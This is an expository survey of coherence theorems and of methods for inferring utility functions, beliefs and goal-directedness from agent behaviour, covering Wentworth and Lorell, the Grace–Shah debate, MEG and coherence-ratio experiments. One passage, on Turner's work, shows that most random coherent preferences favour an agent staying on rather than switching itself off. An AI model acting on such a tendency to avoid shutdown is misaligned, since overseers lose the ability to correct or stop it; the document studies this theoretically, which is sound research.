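*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to infer a model of the environment from the behaviour of an agent that succeeds at many tasks, but doesn't show that the agent has a utility function of its own. Richens and colleagues assume that someone gives the agent a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and that for every goal up to some complexity its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. They don't assume that it satisfies any axioms of rationality. They offer it goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Its first action shows which way is more likely to succeed, and from enough such choices they can estimate the probability of every result of every action. The estimates improve as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer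 sequences of goals, and the bound on their error is zero for results that are certain or impossible. This method reverses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random.

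Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, need only one goal, but they too assume it rather than derive it. Their agent maximises a reward that isn't the same in every state. We start with no idea where the actions lead, so we treat all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning the agent's optimal policy then gives us n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For three rooms and three actions, this is about 4.75 bits, enough to pick out one policy from 27. The proof swaps the effects of actions, as the electrician did with the buttons, to turn any environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Each of the 27 policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments.

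The probability of seeing any given policy is 1/27, whichever non-constant reward the agent is maximising. So an observer who knows which button the agent presses in each room, but not where the buttons lead, learns nothing about which of these rewards it is maximising.

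## Chance and hidden information

In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the agent always knows which state it is in and where each action leads. Its choices can therefore show at most how it ranks the final states. Suppose one agent values rooms A, B and C at 2, 0.5 and 0, and another values them at 2, 1.5 and 0. Both rank the rooms in the same order, so in any deterministic environment the same policies are optimal for both. But suppose each can choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The coin toss is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 on average to both, so the first agent takes it and the second goes to B.

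An ordinal utility function only ranks outcomes, so it can't predict these choices. Predicting them requires a cardinal utility function, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. As with rewards, the cardinal function's zero and unit are arbitrary.

### The axioms about gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. An agent with such preferences acts as an expected utility maximiser if and only if they satisfy four axioms, which *There are no coherence theorems* sets out:

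- Completeness: there are no preferential gaps between lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and any third lottery Z is better than a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

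Shah observed in 2018 that in a deterministic world these axioms require only that the agent have transitive preferences over outcomes. Independence and continuity do not constrain its behaviour, because no action leads to a gamble.

In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one outcome, a pessimist who judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome acts exactly like an expected utility maximiser with the same ranking of outcomes. If he ranks A above B and B above C, he prefers B to any gamble between A and C, even one that gives A 999 times in 1,000. This violates continuity. He also violates independence, because he prefers A to B but is indifferent between a gamble on A or C and a gamble on B or C at the same odds. A strict fit in a deterministic environment is therefore no evidence that an agent maximises *expected* utility.

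### Transitions with known odds

Wentworth and Lorell say that adding chance to the transitions would be easy, though they consider it a narrow form of uncertainty. If P(S′|S,a) is the probability that action a leads from S to S′, the recursion becomes

V[S,t] = max over a of Σ P(S′|S,a) V[S′,t+1],

where the sum runs over all next states. A valuation fits a policy if no change to a single action, followed by a return to the policy, would raise the expected final value. Each such comparison gives a linear inequality in the final values.

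For example, suppose the agent in the three-room world has one move left, and rooms B and C have unreliable lifts.

| From | Agent chooses | Agent rejects | Condition on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay in A | go to B | V(A) ≥ V(B) |
| B | stay in B | lift to A (50%) or C (50%) | V(B) ≥ 0.5V(A) + 0.5V(C) |
| C | lift to A (70%) or back to C (30%) | go to B | 0.7V(A) + 0.3V(C) ≥ V(B) |

If A is worth 2 and C is worth 0, B must be worth between 1 and 1.4. The agent's choices now reveal something about the sizes of the gaps between these values as well as their order.

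Suppose instead that the lift in C reaches A only 25% of the time, and the agent still takes it. The last two rows then require

0.25V(A) + 0.75V(C) ≥ V(B) ≥ 0.5V(A) + 0.5V(C),

so V(C) ≥ V(A). By the second row, V(B) is at least the average of V(A) and V(C), so V(B) ≥ V(A). The first row gives V(A) ≥ V(B), so these two are equal. The second row then gives V(A) ≥ V(C), and all three are equal. Only the uniform valuation fits, although the agent compares just one pair of rooms directly. It rejects an even chance of A to keep B, then gives up B for a one-in-four chance of A.

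Arrows can't represent these conditions, but we can test them with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The differences V(A) − V(B), V(B) − V(C) and V(C) − V(A) add up to zero, so if V isn't uniform, at least one is positive. We restrict V to values between 0 and 1 and maximise each difference in turn. With the 70% lift, V(A) − V(B) can be as large as 0.5, so a non-uniform valuation fits. With the 25% lift, all three maxima are zero, so only a uniform valuation fits. For n final states, n linear programs are enough.

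Even when the environment involves chance, the claim that an agent maximises some utility function over whole histories rules out no deterministic policy. Shah's function gives a point for each action the policy prescribes. Any departure from the policy loses a point however the gambles turn out, so the policy is uniquely optimal.

### When the agent can't see the state

Hidden information causes more trouble. Suppose the agent stands in a hall with two identical doors, one leading to A and the other to C. It doesn't know which is which, and it goes left. Depending on where the left door leads, the agent ends in A when it could have reached C, or in C when it could have reached A. Under the deterministic theorem, these two outcomes count as a reversal, so A and C must be equally good. But the agent may care a great deal about reaching A and be unable to tell which door leads there.

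Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof", because earlier states no longer have values of their own. Suppose V(A) = 2 and V(C) = 0, and the left door leads to A and the right door to C. If an agent assigns probability p to this arrangement and 1 − p to the reverse, going left is worth 2p to it and going right is worth 2(1 − p). The state before the choice is therefore worth 1 to an agent with p = 0.5 and 1.8 to an agent with p = 0.9.

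A recursion still works if it assigns values to beliefs, meaning probability distributions over the hidden states. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proves this by induction on the number of steps left. It also proves that any rule that correctly updates the belief using only the last belief, the action and the new observation must agree with Bayes' rule at every belief the agent can reach. These results help someone designing an agent, but an observer sees only what the agent does and has to infer its beliefs.

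The agent may also use the world to store information. Suppose it has no memory of its own, but before it enters the hall it passes a floor plan and a lamp that it will be able to see from the hall. If both arrangements of the doors are equally likely, it can expect a value of 1 without the lamp. If it switches the lamp on only when the left door leads to A, and later goes left only when the lamp is on, it can expect 2. The lamp has no value in V and doesn't affect which rooms are reachable. An observer who didn't know what the lamp was for might think the agent used it out of habit or because it liked light.

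An agent with no memory may have to act at random when it cannot tell two states apart. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* gives an example in which two states look identical, but the agent must take a different action in each to reach its goal. Any deterministic policy without memory takes the same action in both states and never reaches the goal, whereas an agent that always chooses at random eventually reaches it with probability 1.

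When an agent has limited memory, its best policy may not be optimal from every decision point. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver problem from game theory, a driver has to pass the first exit and take the second. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has passed one. His best policy is to exit with probability ½ at each exit, which succeeds with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. After passing the first exit, he would do better to exit for certain, but he doesn't know he has passed it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a related example to show that a randomised policy can be uniquely optimal among policies without memory. It also shows that memory limits can break the principle behind the recursion, which is that a policy that is optimal now remains optimal at the next step.

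### Inferring beliefs and values together

One choice can fit opposite preferences if we are free to choose the agent's beliefs. If the agent in the hall goes left, it may prefer A and think the left door probably leads to A, or it may prefer C and think the left door probably leads to C.

Observing more choices may not separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. Suppose the agent can take room B, worth 1, or a gamble that leads to either room A or room C, with C worth 0. The gamble is worth 1.5 if the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of reaching A and values A at 3, or if it thinks it has a 75% chance and values A at 2. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that, for this reason, choices under uncertainty barely separate beliefs from utilities in samples of realistic size. Fixing the zero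 and unit of the utility scale doesn't solve the problem.

An observer who knows an agent's goals can infer its beliefs, and vice versa. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that assumed professional tennis players' goals were known and inferred their beliefs about where to serve. Economists often assume instead that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations), then infer what people want. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* also assumes known goals. It recovers the probabilities that govern the environment even if every state looks the same to the agent. This works because the goals concern the true states, so an agent must know the odds to choose well between goals, even though it may never find out that it has achieved one. If the goals concerned only observations,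 an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences by comparing bets with the same prizes. Suppose one door leads to A and the other to C, and the agent doesn't know which. If it prefers A to C and goes left, it must think A is at least as likely to be behind the left door as the right. But Savage's agent has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to possible worlds, and an ordinary environment offers only a few of these choices. Each prize must also be worth the same in every world. Suppose the two arrangements of the doors are equally likely, but gaining A rather than C is worth 2 under the first and 1 under the second. The agent will bet as if the gain were the same under both and the first arrangement were twice as likely. A terminal valuation rules this out if the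 final state includes only the room the agent reaches, but not if it also includes the arrangement of the doors.

Almost any behaviour can be explained if beliefs and goals may vary together without restriction. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) interpret a system as believing it is in a particular environment and trying to bring about a success event at least once. They prove that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial, as when success is certain whatever the system does. A system is uniquely optimal under some interpretation if and only if it is deterministic. Unlike a coherence theorem, this result therefore rules out no deterministic policy.

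Their framework also shows how easily an observer can misread beliefs. Suppose an archer in the dark thinks there is a 60% chance that the target is on his left and a 40% chance that it is on his right. He has two arrows, wants to hit the target at least once, and can't tell whether he has hit it. He should shoot left, then right, because a second arrow to the left would add nothing. He still thinks the target is probably on the left, but his second shot looks like that of someone who thinks it is on the right. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always attribute beliefs that update as if the system had not yet succeeded, even if it has. After the archer's first shot, such a belief would put the target on the right.

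A coherence theorem for hidden information would start from a policy that responds to observations and memories. It would give the exact conditions under which some prior (an initial probability distribution over possible worlds) and some non-uniform terminal valuation together make that policy optimal, and show how far the policy determines them. Besides the uniform valuation, it would need to exclude other empty solutions. For instance, a prior that gives some observation probability 0 puts no constraint on what the agent does after that observation. The test would also be harder. If either the prior or the valuation is known, the conditions are linear in the other. If neither is known, the conditions contain products of unknowns, so the linear programs used for known odds no longer apply.

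### From undominated choices to beliefs

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem takes an agent's values as given and derives only its beliefs. In Arbital's statement of the theorem, the agent has numerical utilities for outcomes and makes observations that rule out some possible worlds. If no other strategy dominates the agent's strategy, the agent's strategy maximises expected utility for some prior, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

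We can see how this works by adding a third door to the hall, one that always leads to B.

| Choice | Value if left leads to A | Value if right leads to A |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 2 | 0 |
| Right door | 0 | 2 |
| Coin toss between left and right | 1 | 1 |
| Door to B | V(B) | V(B) |

If V(B) = 0.5, the coin toss is better than B in both worlds. No prior makes B the best choice, because the left or right door, whichever seems more likely to lead to A, has an expected value of at least 1. If V(B) = 1.5, nothing dominates B, and B is the best choice whenever the probability that left leads to A is between ¼ and ¾.

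The general proof for two worlds uses the same comparison. We plot each strategy as a point, with its value in one world on the horizontal axis and its value in the other on the vertical axis. Since the agent can randomise, the points form a region with no dents in its edge. An undominated strategy lies on the region's upper right edge, so we can draw a straight line that touches the region there without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the relative probabilities of the two worlds.

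This argument depends on randomising. Without the coin toss, no strategy would dominate B when V(B) is 0.5, although B would still not be the best choice under any prior. The coin toss dominates B only because the values are cardinal. An observer who knew only that the ranking was A, B, C could explain the choice of B by setting V(B) to 1.5.

With finitely many possible worlds and finite losses, every undominated strategy is optimal for some prior, but this can fail when there are infinitely many worlds (Duanmu and Roy, 2016, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*). *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the result by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Its theorem also assumes that the agent can randomise between strategies.

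### Refusing to play

*Let’s look for coherence theorems* examines whether avoiding dominated strategies could give an agent utilities as well as probabilities. It considers games that may go on forever, in which the player remembers everything and the outcomes are ranked but have no numerical values. It proves that an undominated strategy in such games need not maximise expected utility.

In the counterexample, the world contains a hidden whole number. The player may refuse to play, which leaves things as they are, or choose a number by pressing "increment" as many times as they like and then stopping. They lose if their number matches the hidden one and win otherwise. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing.

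No strategy dominates refusing, because whichever number the player chooses, there is a world in which they lose. But no prior and utilities make refusing optimal. Let G be the gain from winning and L the loss from losing, both compared with refusing. If a number n has probability pₙ, choosing it has an expected advantage over refusing of

(1 − pₙ)G − pₙL,

which is positive whenever pₙ is less than G/(G + L). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some number must be this improbable. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, at least one of any 1,000,002 numbers has a probability below 1 in 1,000,001, and the player should choose it.

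The counterexample depends on having only an order of outcomes. If the player knows that L is a million times G, they can pick at random from 1,000,002 numbers. Their expected gain is at least G/1,000,002 in every world, so this randomised strategy dominates refusing. But if the player knows only the order, no such strategy works for every possible pair of utilities, because a large enough loss would make the expected gain negative.

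One commenter thought the post's test of domination was too lenient, since a player who turns down every good bet merely because it could go wrong seems to be making a mistake. The author replied that one can't call a bet good without odds, and that the theorem was supposed to show that the player has odds in the first place.

The post says the claim does hold for one-turn games, by the complete class theorem. This can't cover games with infinitely many options, because the player could just as well name a number in a single turn. The post doesn't settle whether the claim holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns. If such a game also has finitely many possible actions, observations and outcomes, it reduces to a one-turn game, because the player can choose a complete strategy at the start.

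## From a fitted utility function to a goal

Suppose a non-uniform valuation fits an agent's policy in every environment an observer has tried. On the goal reading of the claim, the agent also pursues whatever ranks highly in that valuation. The fit alone can't establish this, because the same valuations fit both of the machines that always go to room A, and only one of them stores values and searches for the best room. Defenders of the goal reading therefore need another premise, and they disagree about which one.

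In a discussion with Grace, Shah granted that coherence arguments work if we assume that an agent cares about things, and that these are probably simple things. But that assumption already includes goal-directedness. He denied that principles of rationality let us infer "this system cares about something" from "this system is superintelligent". He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system would care about nothing, and he doubted whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. On balance he still expected superintelligent systems to have goals, but he thought it would depend on how people built them.

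### Predicting a system by its goals

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but asks when it is a good idea to model a system as an expected utility maximiser, rather than whether it is possible. A system seems goal-directed to an observer if modelling it this way is her best way of predicting it.

Describing a system by its goal may be best because it saves effort. An opponent could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but it is easier to ask what she would do to win in its position. Or the description may be best because it is shorter. Fernandez considers a robot that only twitches. One program predicts the robot's behaviour by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world and picks the action that scores highest under a utility function fitted to the twitching. The second program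 is longer and no more accurate, so the robot isn't goal-directed.

For example, if an agent is in a maze of 10,000 squares with four possible moves from each, a list of its moves takes 2 bits per square, or 20,000 bits. If the agent always takes the shortest route to one square, we can instead give a general route-finding program and use about 14 bits to name the square. This goal-based description is shorter if the program takes less than about 2,500 bytes. For a policy with no pattern, the utility function would have to contain the whole list, so adding the program only makes the description longer.

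In the three rooms, "go to A" is shorter than any search program, so neither machine is goal-directed by this test, even the one that searches.

Shah replied that the definition was close to one of his own but couldn't support an argument about danger. Many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, but that gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. A defender of the definition answered that it was also meant to cover mice, which have goals without being dangerous. On this view, a system becomes more dangerous as the optimiser that best models it becomes more powerful. Another commenter pointed out that to apply the test to a proposed AI design, we would first have to work out how the system would behave. We could then check whether it would deceive us, without asking whether it has goals.

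### Pressure on agents with preferences

Grace objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas coherence could make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Grace also argues that coherence constrains combinations of behaviour and internal preferences, so behaviour that an observer can rationalise may still be incoherent given what the agent actually wants.

She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple has a reason to agree, and will probably drive off when they do.

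In another example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than at the start and can use the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function fits these purchases. But if the program wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it trades one for the other.

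Pressure towards coherence can come from the agent itself, from the people who build it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects this pressure to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. If an agent values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will more probably settle on 12 than come to want one particular sequence of trades. It then wastes less and works harder for what it already wanted, so coherence tends to make agents more goal-directed.

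She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent, and the argument may not apply to a system without preferences. A commenter added that an agent could guard against one particular way of losing money, which would be easier than making all its preferences consistent.

In their discussion, Grace and Shah largely agreed. Both thought coherence can push an agent with weak goals towards stronger ones, though neither knew how strongly. Shah's main doubt was about the earlier step, from being intelligent to having weak goals.

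Ngo thought this left out the main problem, that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser. Shah's objection applies if the definition refers only to behaviour, and if it refers to internal features, someone has to say which ones. Grace tentatively defines a preference as roughly a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a definition in terms of behaviour.

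Ngo compared utility to the health points of game characters, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die from too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Another participant answered that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should allocate care as if patients had them. Ngo agreed that such a proof could help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists. But he said that someone who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would overlook its cells and metabolic pathways. His objection therefore allows using a fitted valuation to predict an agent's choices, but not treating it as a description of how the agent works.

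### Steering distant outcomes

Wentworth argues, without mentioning internal preferences, that a utility function that fits a system usually depends mostly on details near the system in space and time. But if a system strongly influences distant parts of the world, for example by making and carrying out long-term plans, he argues that it must approximately maximise a utility function over those distant parts.

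In the fully connected rooms, for example, suppose the agent has one move left and is equally likely to start in any room. The policies that fit only the uniform valuation lead from each starting room to a different final room, so the final room is as uncertain as the starting room was. Every other policy makes some final rooms more likely than others, so only coherent agents steer the outcome in this environment.

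In other cases, an incoherent agent can steer very effectively. Imagine 100 lobbies, each with doors to rooms A, B and C. An agent with one move left goes to A from 98 of them, to B from one and to C from one. These choices contradict one another unless the agent values all three rooms equally. If every lobby is an equally likely start, though, the agent ends in A 98% of the time. A valuation of 1 for A and 0 for the others describes it well, since the agent falls short of the maximum by only 0.02 on average. Wentworth's claim is therefore right if "approximately" refers to an average over starting points, but the theorem's condition applies to each decision point separately, so an agent can fail it and still pursue a distant goal.

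A commenter on the August theorem objected that it assumes its conclusion. Older theorems derive a utility function from preferences, whereas this one starts by assigning values to outcomes and then identifies the policies that maximise them. The commenter thought this was also why the proof needed no trades or adversaries.

Wentworth replied that optimising part of the world, in the usual sense, means maximising some utility function over that part, as he had argued elsewhere. His earlier argument did not specify what does the optimising. The theorem adds this, because it concerns whether a system's policy could be maximising such a function. The commenter accepted this and said they had misunderstood the theorem's scope.

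The objection applies to only half of the theorem. In the converse, we start from the policy alone and construct a valuation from its choices, much as economists construct a utility function from purchases.

Wentworth's answer doesn't remove another of the commenter's objections, that a system might prefer having more of some resource and make long-term plans to get it without being a determined maximiser of it. Its preferences might have gaps, for instance. The agent with the egg and the album always took an extra dollar when it already had the egg, but only the uniform valuation fitted its policy.

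### Keeping options open

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, found that coherence can change the probability of some behaviour, as Grace suggested, but that the effect depends on what the utility function is defined over. He proved that relabelling the outcomes in a preference ordering that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms relabels its utility function in the same way, so his earlier theorems about utility functions also apply to coherent preferences. In the environments these theorems cover, most of the possible relabellings produce preferences that favour staying alive and keeping options open.

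For example, suppose an agent first chooses whether to switch itself off or stay on, and if it stays on, it then goes left or right. There are six ways to rank the final states (off, left and right) without ties. Off comes first in two of these rankings, so staying on is optimal under the other four. If all six rankings are equally likely, a coherent agent stays on with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for an agent whose first action is picked at random.

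Suppose instead that utility depends on the history of actions and observations, and that the agent can still choose left or right after switching itself off, though the choice has no effect. There are then four histories, two that begin with switching off and two that begin with staying on, so each first action is best in half of the possible orderings of these histories. More generally, in a deterministic environment with m actions and T steps, mᵀ⁻¹ histories follow each first action, whatever it does to the world, so every first action is equally likely to be best.

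Turner concludes that we can't predict anything about behaviour from coherence over action-observation histories. We already knew that a utility function over histories can fit any policy. His result adds that coherence over histories doesn't make any behaviour more likely either, so it also answers Grace's point about probability in the case of histories.

Both conclusions depend on all relabellings being equally likely, but people who build agents would favour some outcomes over others. The calculation for histories also counts actions that do nothing. If we left these out of the example, there would be three histories, and two-thirds of the orders would again favour staying on.

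### Drawing rewards at random

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, by Dylan Xu, Ngo and Martín Soto, uses a comparison of this kind to measure coherence. The coherence of a policy π is

C(π) = P(π | draw a reward function, then an optimal policy) / P(π | draw a policy).

A value of 1 means that the policy is no evidence either way. The example with three final states has four policies, because each policy specifies left or right even if the agent switches itself off. With random values for the final states, each policy that stays on scores (1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3, and each policy that switches off scores (1/6)/(1/4) = 2/3.

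Xu, Ngo and Soto give every transition a reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. They also try a version that favours simple reward functions, in which only a random number of transitions have rewards. Few random reward functions make any particular policy optimal, so estimating the ratio directly is impractical. Instead, they train a classifier to predict whether a policy came from a reward function or was drawn at random. If the two sources are equally common and the classifier gives probability p to the first, Bayes' theorem gives C(π) = p/(1 − p).

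The experiment used 10,000 generated deterministic environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, in which the agent could always stay where it was. Half were solved for an optimal policy, and the rest were given random policies. The best single predictor of whether a policy was optimal or random was the number of states in which it stayed put forever, which was higher for random policies. The next best was the number of onward moves available from the states the policy visited, which was higher for optimal policies. This agrees with Turner's work on keeping options open. Combining predictors raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did little better than logistic regression.

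In less structured environments, where each action led to random states, no optimal policy came up more than three times across 10,000 random reward functions. The paper concludes that the distribution of optimal policies was roughly uniform. But if these environments also had ten states and four actions, there were 4¹⁰ possible policies, or about a million. Even if only a fifth of them were ever optimal, and equally often, we would expect no policy to come up more than three times. The test could therefore have missed large differences in how often policies were optimal.

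A sequel, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, applies the idea to Taxi, a simple game in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger. The paper compares 50 policies trained on rewards at final states only with 50 trained on rewards for every transition. Classifiers learned to distinguish the two groups with a test loss below 0.2. The classifiers also gave new policies the expected ratings, including coherent policies that the experimenters had made less coherent by changing 70 to 80 actions.

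However, as policies trained longer on the game's own reward, their ratings rose until about 10,000 episodes and then fell, even though longer training should bring a policy closer to optimal. The classifiers had learned from policies trained for 1,000 episodes, so they may partly have been detecting signs of short training.

### Regions without reward

When every transition has its own reward and the agent has one move left, the ratio can't distinguish between policies. In the three fully connected rooms, the best move from each room then depends on separate random rewards, so all 27 policies are equally likely and all score 1.

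In a discussion with Ngo, Wentworth proposed testing policies where there are no rewards. Ngo then suggested drawing a boundary around such a region, so that the agent gains something only by leaving through one of several exits. He proposed three tests of coherence:

- The agent always takes the shortest path to the exit it uses.
- For every pair of exits, there is a number k such that it goes to one unless the other is at least k steps nearer.
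- These comparisons rank all the exits.

For instance, suppose a corridor runs from exit X at square 0 to exit Y at square 10. An agent goes to X when it starts on any square from 1 to 7, and to Y when it starts on 8 or 9. At square 7, Y is four steps nearer than X, but the agent still chooses X. At square 8, Y is six steps nearer and the agent chooses Y, so k can be 5 or 6. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, Y must be worth between 0.9⁶ and 0.9⁴ times as much as X, or about 53% to 66% as much.

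Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that fixed exit values fit the agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y unless Y is at least three steps nearer, and Y to Z unless Z is at least three steps nearer. With a constant discount factor, X's advantage over Y is worth two to three steps, as is Y's over Z, so X's advantage over Z must be worth four to six. If the agent chooses Z over X as soon as Z is one step nearer, no fixed values fit, even though the exits still have a consistent ranking.

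The first test also assumes that delay leaves the agent worse off. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, only the state at time T matters, so an agent with more time than it needs may take a detour and still be coherent.

### Measuring goals by prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it.

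Calculating MEG for a utility function U starts with a model of agents at every level of competence. For each average utility an agent could achieve, the model uses the policy that achieves it with the most random choices. When there is one decision, this policy takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), where β measures competence. The next step is to find the β that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy with this β gives to the agent's actions, minus the same average for random guessing.

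In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best model has β = ln 2 and predicts the 80% exactly, so

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of 0.69, the highest possible with two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the rationality parameter β can be negative. Multiplying the utility function U by any constant other than zero doesn't change the score, and MEG is zero if U depends only on things the agent can't affect.

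When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen variables. We can compare this measure with the ratio that Xu, Ngo and Soto use by applying both to three policies in the fully connected rooms. The agent has one move left and is equally likely to start in each room.

| Policy | Ratio, value depends on final room | MEG, value depends on final room | Ratio, value also depends on start | MEG, value also depends on start |
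|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | 9 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Stay in A or B, go from C to A | 0 | 0.46 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

If the rooms are given random values, no two rooms tie. Each room is therefore best with probability 1/3, and the policy of always going to A scores (1/3)/(1/27) = 9. The second policy fits only if A and B tie, so its ratio is 0. For MEG, the best prediction assigns each room a probability equal to how often the agent ends there. MEG is therefore ln 3 minus the entropy of the final room, which measures how far the agent narrows down the outcome.

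If utility can also depend on the starting room, then for any policy, some utility function makes the policy's move from each starting room the only best one. Every policy then gets the highest possible MEG, and every ratio falls to 1. MEG uses whichever utility function in the class best fits the observed behaviour, while the ratio averages over random ones. MEG therefore requires someone to restrict the class of utility functions, and the ratio requires someone to choose a probability distribution over them.

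MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy has maximal MEG with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. They suggest leaving actions out of the variables or penalising complicated utility functions. But if the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, MEG may be misleadingly low.

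"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes the agent an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for cliff squares and −1 for other squares. The paper enlarges the goal from one square to four and measures the MEG of optimal policies, both with respect to the true reward and with respect to utility functions that a neural network could represent.

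| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of purpose, and the score mostly falls as the goal grows, although it rises slightly from three squares to four. The second column stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the search found no utility function that predicted the behaviour as well as the true reward. This can happen because the search guarantees only a lower bound on the highest MEG.

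In another experiment, the agent sometimes acted at random. When it did so 10% of the time, MEG for the true reward was only 2.4, compared with 26.1 for the best utility function found. At 50%, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9. One likely reason for the low scores is that agents in the model make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent made both equally often. An agent with a low MEG may therefore have a goal but make mistakes that don't fit the model's pattern.

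A high MEG also does not show that the agent wants the measured outcome for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, MEG is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. An agent that pursues only the later outcome will therefore also appear to pursue the intermediate state.

MEG also describes behaviour only in the circumstances where someone measures it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those circumstances might distinguish true goals, which would still predict behaviour, from spurious ones. Blocking room A would distinguish the two machines, since only the one that searches would go to B. But someone could add "if A is blocked, go to B" to the other machine's list, and the two would again behave alike. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering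 a system's internal algorithm could have advantages here, but in 2024 they considered such methods to be at a very early stage for neural networks.
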